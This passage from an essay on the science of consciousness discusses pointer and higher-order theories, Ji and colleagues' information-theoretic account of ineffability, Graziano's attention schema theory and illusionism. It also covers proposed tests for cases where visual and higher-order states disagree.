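Evidence from brain stimulation poses a problem for pointer theories. When surgeons stimulate visual areas with electrodes, patients report changes in what they see. According to Block, a survey of stimulation studies found that, with a few exceptions, stimulating the prefrontal cortex does not reliably disturb ongoing perception, such as a patient's view of the doctor's face. One would expect a disturbed pointer to fail or point to something else. Defenders reply that crude stimulation may have little effect because prefrontal representations are spread over many neurons, or that stimulation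 may interfere with the patient's ability to report a change. Block agrees that the finding warrants caution.

### From experience to words

Someone can see many more shades than they can remember, and remember more than they can name. Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, treat this as a series of coarse-grainings. The richness of an experience S is its entropy, H(S), and its ineffability is the information that a later stage loses. If M is the verbal report,

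ineffability = H(S | M).

They model working memory as a system whose activity settles into patterns called attractors, as a Hopfield network settles into a stored letter. Many different paths of activity lead to the same attractor, and only the attractor lasts long enough for other processes, including speech, to use it. A report therefore can't contain more information about the experience than the attractor does.

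Suppose someone can experience 64 shades of colour, all equally likely. Their working memory has 8 attractors, each reached from 8 of the shades. They know only 4 colour words, each covering two attractors.

| Stage | Possible values | Information about the shade | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 64 | 6 bits | 0 |
| Working memory | 8 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Word | 4 | 2 bits | 4 bits |

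The word leaves 16 possible shades. Ji and colleagues argue that such losses help explain why experience seems to escape description, without supposing that it contains anything non-physical. There is some evidence that brain activity becomes discrete in this way. Bathellier and colleagues found that local groups of neurons in the mouse auditory cortex switched abruptly between a few patterns. A classifier given only each group's pattern could identify sounds with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 87.3% from the full activity, so the coarse-graining discarded very little information about which sound the mouse had heard.

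The model also suggests how people know that they have lost something. An attractor could include an estimate of how many states lead to it. If one attractor covers 32 shades and another covers 2, the first loses 5 bits and the second loses 1, and the person could report that there was more to the first experience than to the second. Ji and colleagues apply this to Sperling's experiments, whose participants insisted that they had seen more letters than they could name. Working memory might hold the letters in the row they had to report, a rough description of the whole grid and an estimate of what that description left out, in which case the participants were right.

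Entropy can fail to measure what is lost when one person describes an experience to another. Suppose that whenever Alice thinks about tennis, Bob thinks about Beethoven. His thoughts predict hers perfectly, so the loss measured by entropy is zero, but we wouldn't say he understands what she is thinking. For communication between people, Ji and colleagues therefore prefer Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a given state. They prove an upper bound on the average length of a program that reconstructs Alice's experience from her words and Bob's brain. The bound is the sum of the loss between her experience and her words, the length of a program that converts Bob's brain into hers, and a constant.

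Ji and colleagues use this result to discuss Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. When she first sees red, she seems to learn something new, which some philosophers take as evidence that experience isn't physical. Ji and colleagues reply that knowing how a brain responds to red is different from having a brain that can respond that way. The reply is reasonable, but the theorem adds little to it, because the theorem only sets an upper limit on how hard an experience is to reconstruct. The limit rises as two brains become less alike, but the actual difficulty might be well below it.

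The measure also applies to things that have no experiences. If all 10,000 combinations of readings in the chemical plant are equally likely, they have about 13.3 bits of entropy, and the overheating lamp preserves about 1. The lamp therefore loses about 12.3 bits, which the measure counts as ineffability. Ji and colleagues deliberately don't say whether the conscious state is the path through working memory, the attractor or something derived from them. If there is an experience, their account explains why it would be hard to put into words.

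### A simplified model of attention

Attention schema theory tries to explain why people claim to have experiences. *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious* (Graziano, 2019) starts from the premise that a brain can't make a claim without containing the information on which the claim is based. Someone looking at an apple might have the information that it is red, which is enough for the claim "the apple is red". But the claim "I have an experience of red" needs further information. According to the theory, that information comes from the brain's simplified model of its own attention.

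He compares the model of attention with the model that lets people know where their arm is when their eyes are closed. The arm model covers the arm's size, shape and movement, but leaves out muscle fibres and blood vessels, and it can be wrong. A model of attention would omit neurons, synapses and the competition between signals. It would describe attention as a vague thing inside the person that can take hold of an apple or a thought, make it vivid and allow the person to act on it. Because this description includes no physical mechanism, a brain that relied on it would claim to have a non-physical inner experience.

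Graziano argues that attention is the right thing for such a model to track, because people who report being conscious of something are nearly always attending to it. Researchers have found attention without awareness, but he thinks nobody has convincingly shown awareness without attention. He defines attention as any strengthening of one signal relative to others, so a person can attend to several things at once. This broad definition makes awareness without attention harder to find.

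The philosopher François Kammerer asks why people are so convinced that consciousness has no physical properties. If the brain's model of attention merely leaves out physical details, people should think of consciousness as something whose physical properties they don't know. Graziano answers by comparing it to a tap on the shoulder. The brain's model of touch doesn't represent taste as absent, but people still don't wonder whether a tap might be salty, because taste is irrelevant to touch. Physical properties could be irrelevant to the model of attention in the same way.

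This explains why people don't ask what consciousness weighs. It explains less well why many people find consciousness mysterious, since nobody finds it mysterious that touch has no taste. Coarse-graining only removes information. For people to become convinced that experience is non-physical, the brain must also do something with the information that remains, such as compare the inner "thing" with ordinary objects and conclude that it isn't one of them.

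A related account starts from the fact that the cortex can work on only one main thought at a time. A brain that learns to predict its own activity would come to represent this limit, perhaps as a container called "awareness" that can hold an apple, a plan or a memory. Thinking of an apple would then be different from thinking that an apple is in one's awareness. The container is a fairly accurate summary, but it fails over very short times. When someone hears the word "smile" over 0.4 seconds, the brain at first considers several words, then settles on one. Afterwards the person remembers having heard the beginning of "smile" from the start. The sequence of states that occurred in the brain differs from the one it pieced together in hindsight, and the simple picture of a stream of consciousness merges the two. On this account, there may be no answer to what the person was experiencing 0.1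 seconds into the word.

Both accounts explain why a brain would describe itself as having an inner awareness. Illusionists hold that this leaves nothing further to explain. In their view, experience as people usually conceive of it, private and beyond full description, doesn't exist, and the task is to explain why it seems to. Graziano accepts that his theory is close to illusionism, especially Daniel Dennett's version, but prefers to call it an engineering theory. He says it explains how a machine makes claims, not how it generates experiences or illusions. To show how convincing a false self-description could be, he imagines altering all the information in a girl's brain to fit the claim "I'm a puppy", which would leave her no reason to doubt it.

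Realists reply that experience is more than something people claim to have. As Ji and colleagues put the view, it is the standpoint from which a person observes everything else, so no theory can leave it unexplained. Realists can also argue that explaining what causes a belief doesn't by itself show that the belief is false. In Graziano's own comparison, the brain's model of the arm explains why people claim to have an arm, and they do have one.

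The illusionist can answer that the arm is part of the explanation because the model normally tracks it. If the other model tracks attention, then attention explains the claims about experience, and anything beyond attention has no part in the explanation. People would make the same claims whether or not anything extra existed, so their claims are no evidence for it. A realist can reply that experience *is* attention, or the brain's model of it, under a misleading description. That is consistent with the theory, but the realist must then accept that introspection gets an important property of experience wrong. A realist who thinks experience is something extra must explain how people came to know about it.

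Fleming gives attention a smaller role. In his model, information about attention helps the brain estimate how reliable its visual signals are, which affects whether it judges that something is present. A summary of attention would then be evidence about whether one is seeing something, but it would not be the awareness itself.

### When the summary and the visual state disagree

If a summary can be wrong about what it summarises, it should be possible for the visual system to represent a surface as green while a higher-order state represents the person as seeing red. What would the person experience?

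| View | Visual state is green | There is no visual state |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal | Red | Red |
| Lau and Brown | Depends on how the two levels combine | Some experience is possible |
| Pointers, if they have no colour content | Green | Nothing to point to |
| Block's argument | Green | No experience of red |

According to Fleming and Shea, Rosenthal holds that the content of the higher-order thought determines what the experience is like. If the thought represents the visual state as red when it isn't, the thought is wrong about the visual state but can't be wrong about the experience, because having the thought makes the person experience red. The same reasoning applies when there is no visual state. Some defenders of the view accept this openly, and Block quotes one who holds that "one can be in a conscious state even if that state does not exist".

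Lau and Brown argued in 2019 that people can have conscious experiences without first-order representations. If first-order and higher-order representations both normally contribute to experience, their view needs a rule for cases where the two conflict. Letting the higher-order state determine the general colour and the visual state the shade would not work when the first represents red and the second green, because no shade of green is also a shade of red. On Lau's later theory, similarities among the indices determine what the experience is like, so an index for red should produce an experience of red even when the visual state is green.

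The awareness state in Fleming's model doesn't represent colour, so it can't conflict with the perceptual states over colour. It can only be wrong about whether something is there. Even then, the two levels affect each other, because the model generates perceptual states from the top down when the awareness state is "present". A false "present" might therefore create some of the visual activity that would make it true.

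Block argues that no thought, even one of a special kind, is enough to give someone an experience. He can think that he is seeing a surface that is pure red and pure green all over, but the thought doesn't give him that experience. To have it, people need equipment that follows their eye movements and keeps the image on the same part of the retina, so that the visual system can signal red and green together.

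The example shows that a thought people form at will is not enough. A higher-order theorist can reply that perception automatically produces the relevant state, but only in someone who has the equipment. On either account, someone without the equipment would not have the experience, so the example doesn't show whether the equipment works through the visual state alone.

Block also argues that if the brain represents each experience twice, the two versions should sometimes conflict, yet nobody has given convincing evidence that they do. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers remove the colour from the parts of a picture far from where the person is looking, and many people fail to notice. Supporters of full re-representation say that the prefrontal cortex still represents a colourful scene, and that people experience what it represents. Block thinks people may see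 the lack of colour without applying the concept "colourless" to it. Pointer theories need an explanation like his, because a pointer has no colour content to fill in what is missing.

Comparing prefrontal activity in people who fail to notice the missing colour with the activity that a fully coloured picture produces would help decide between these explanations. If the two differ, full re-representation's explanation of the case fails. If they are similar, the two brain systems do mismatch, but what the mismatch means is still disputed, because the prefrontal activity could be a mistaken belief about what the person sees.

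Direct intervention has a similar problem. An experimenter might hold the visual activity at "green", switch the higher-order state to "red" and ask what the person sees. The answer would probably be "red" on every view, since reports depend on the higher-order state. Rosenthal would take the report as true, while someone persuaded by Block would say the person experienced green and was mistaken about it.

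Fleming and Shea suggest a less direct test: seeing how stimulating or disabling the prefrontal cortex affects judgements of similarity. If the higher-order state determines what colours are like, disturbing its structure should change which colours people find alike, even when the structure of the visual activity stays the same. If the visual state determines it, those judgements should stay the same, provided that people can still compare colours and report the result. Experimenters could check that ability by asking people to make other comparisons of equal difficulty, such as which of two numbers is larger. A change confined to colour would favour theories on which the higher-order state carries the content, but would not prove them, because the disturbance could distort people's judgements about colours without changing how colours look to them.
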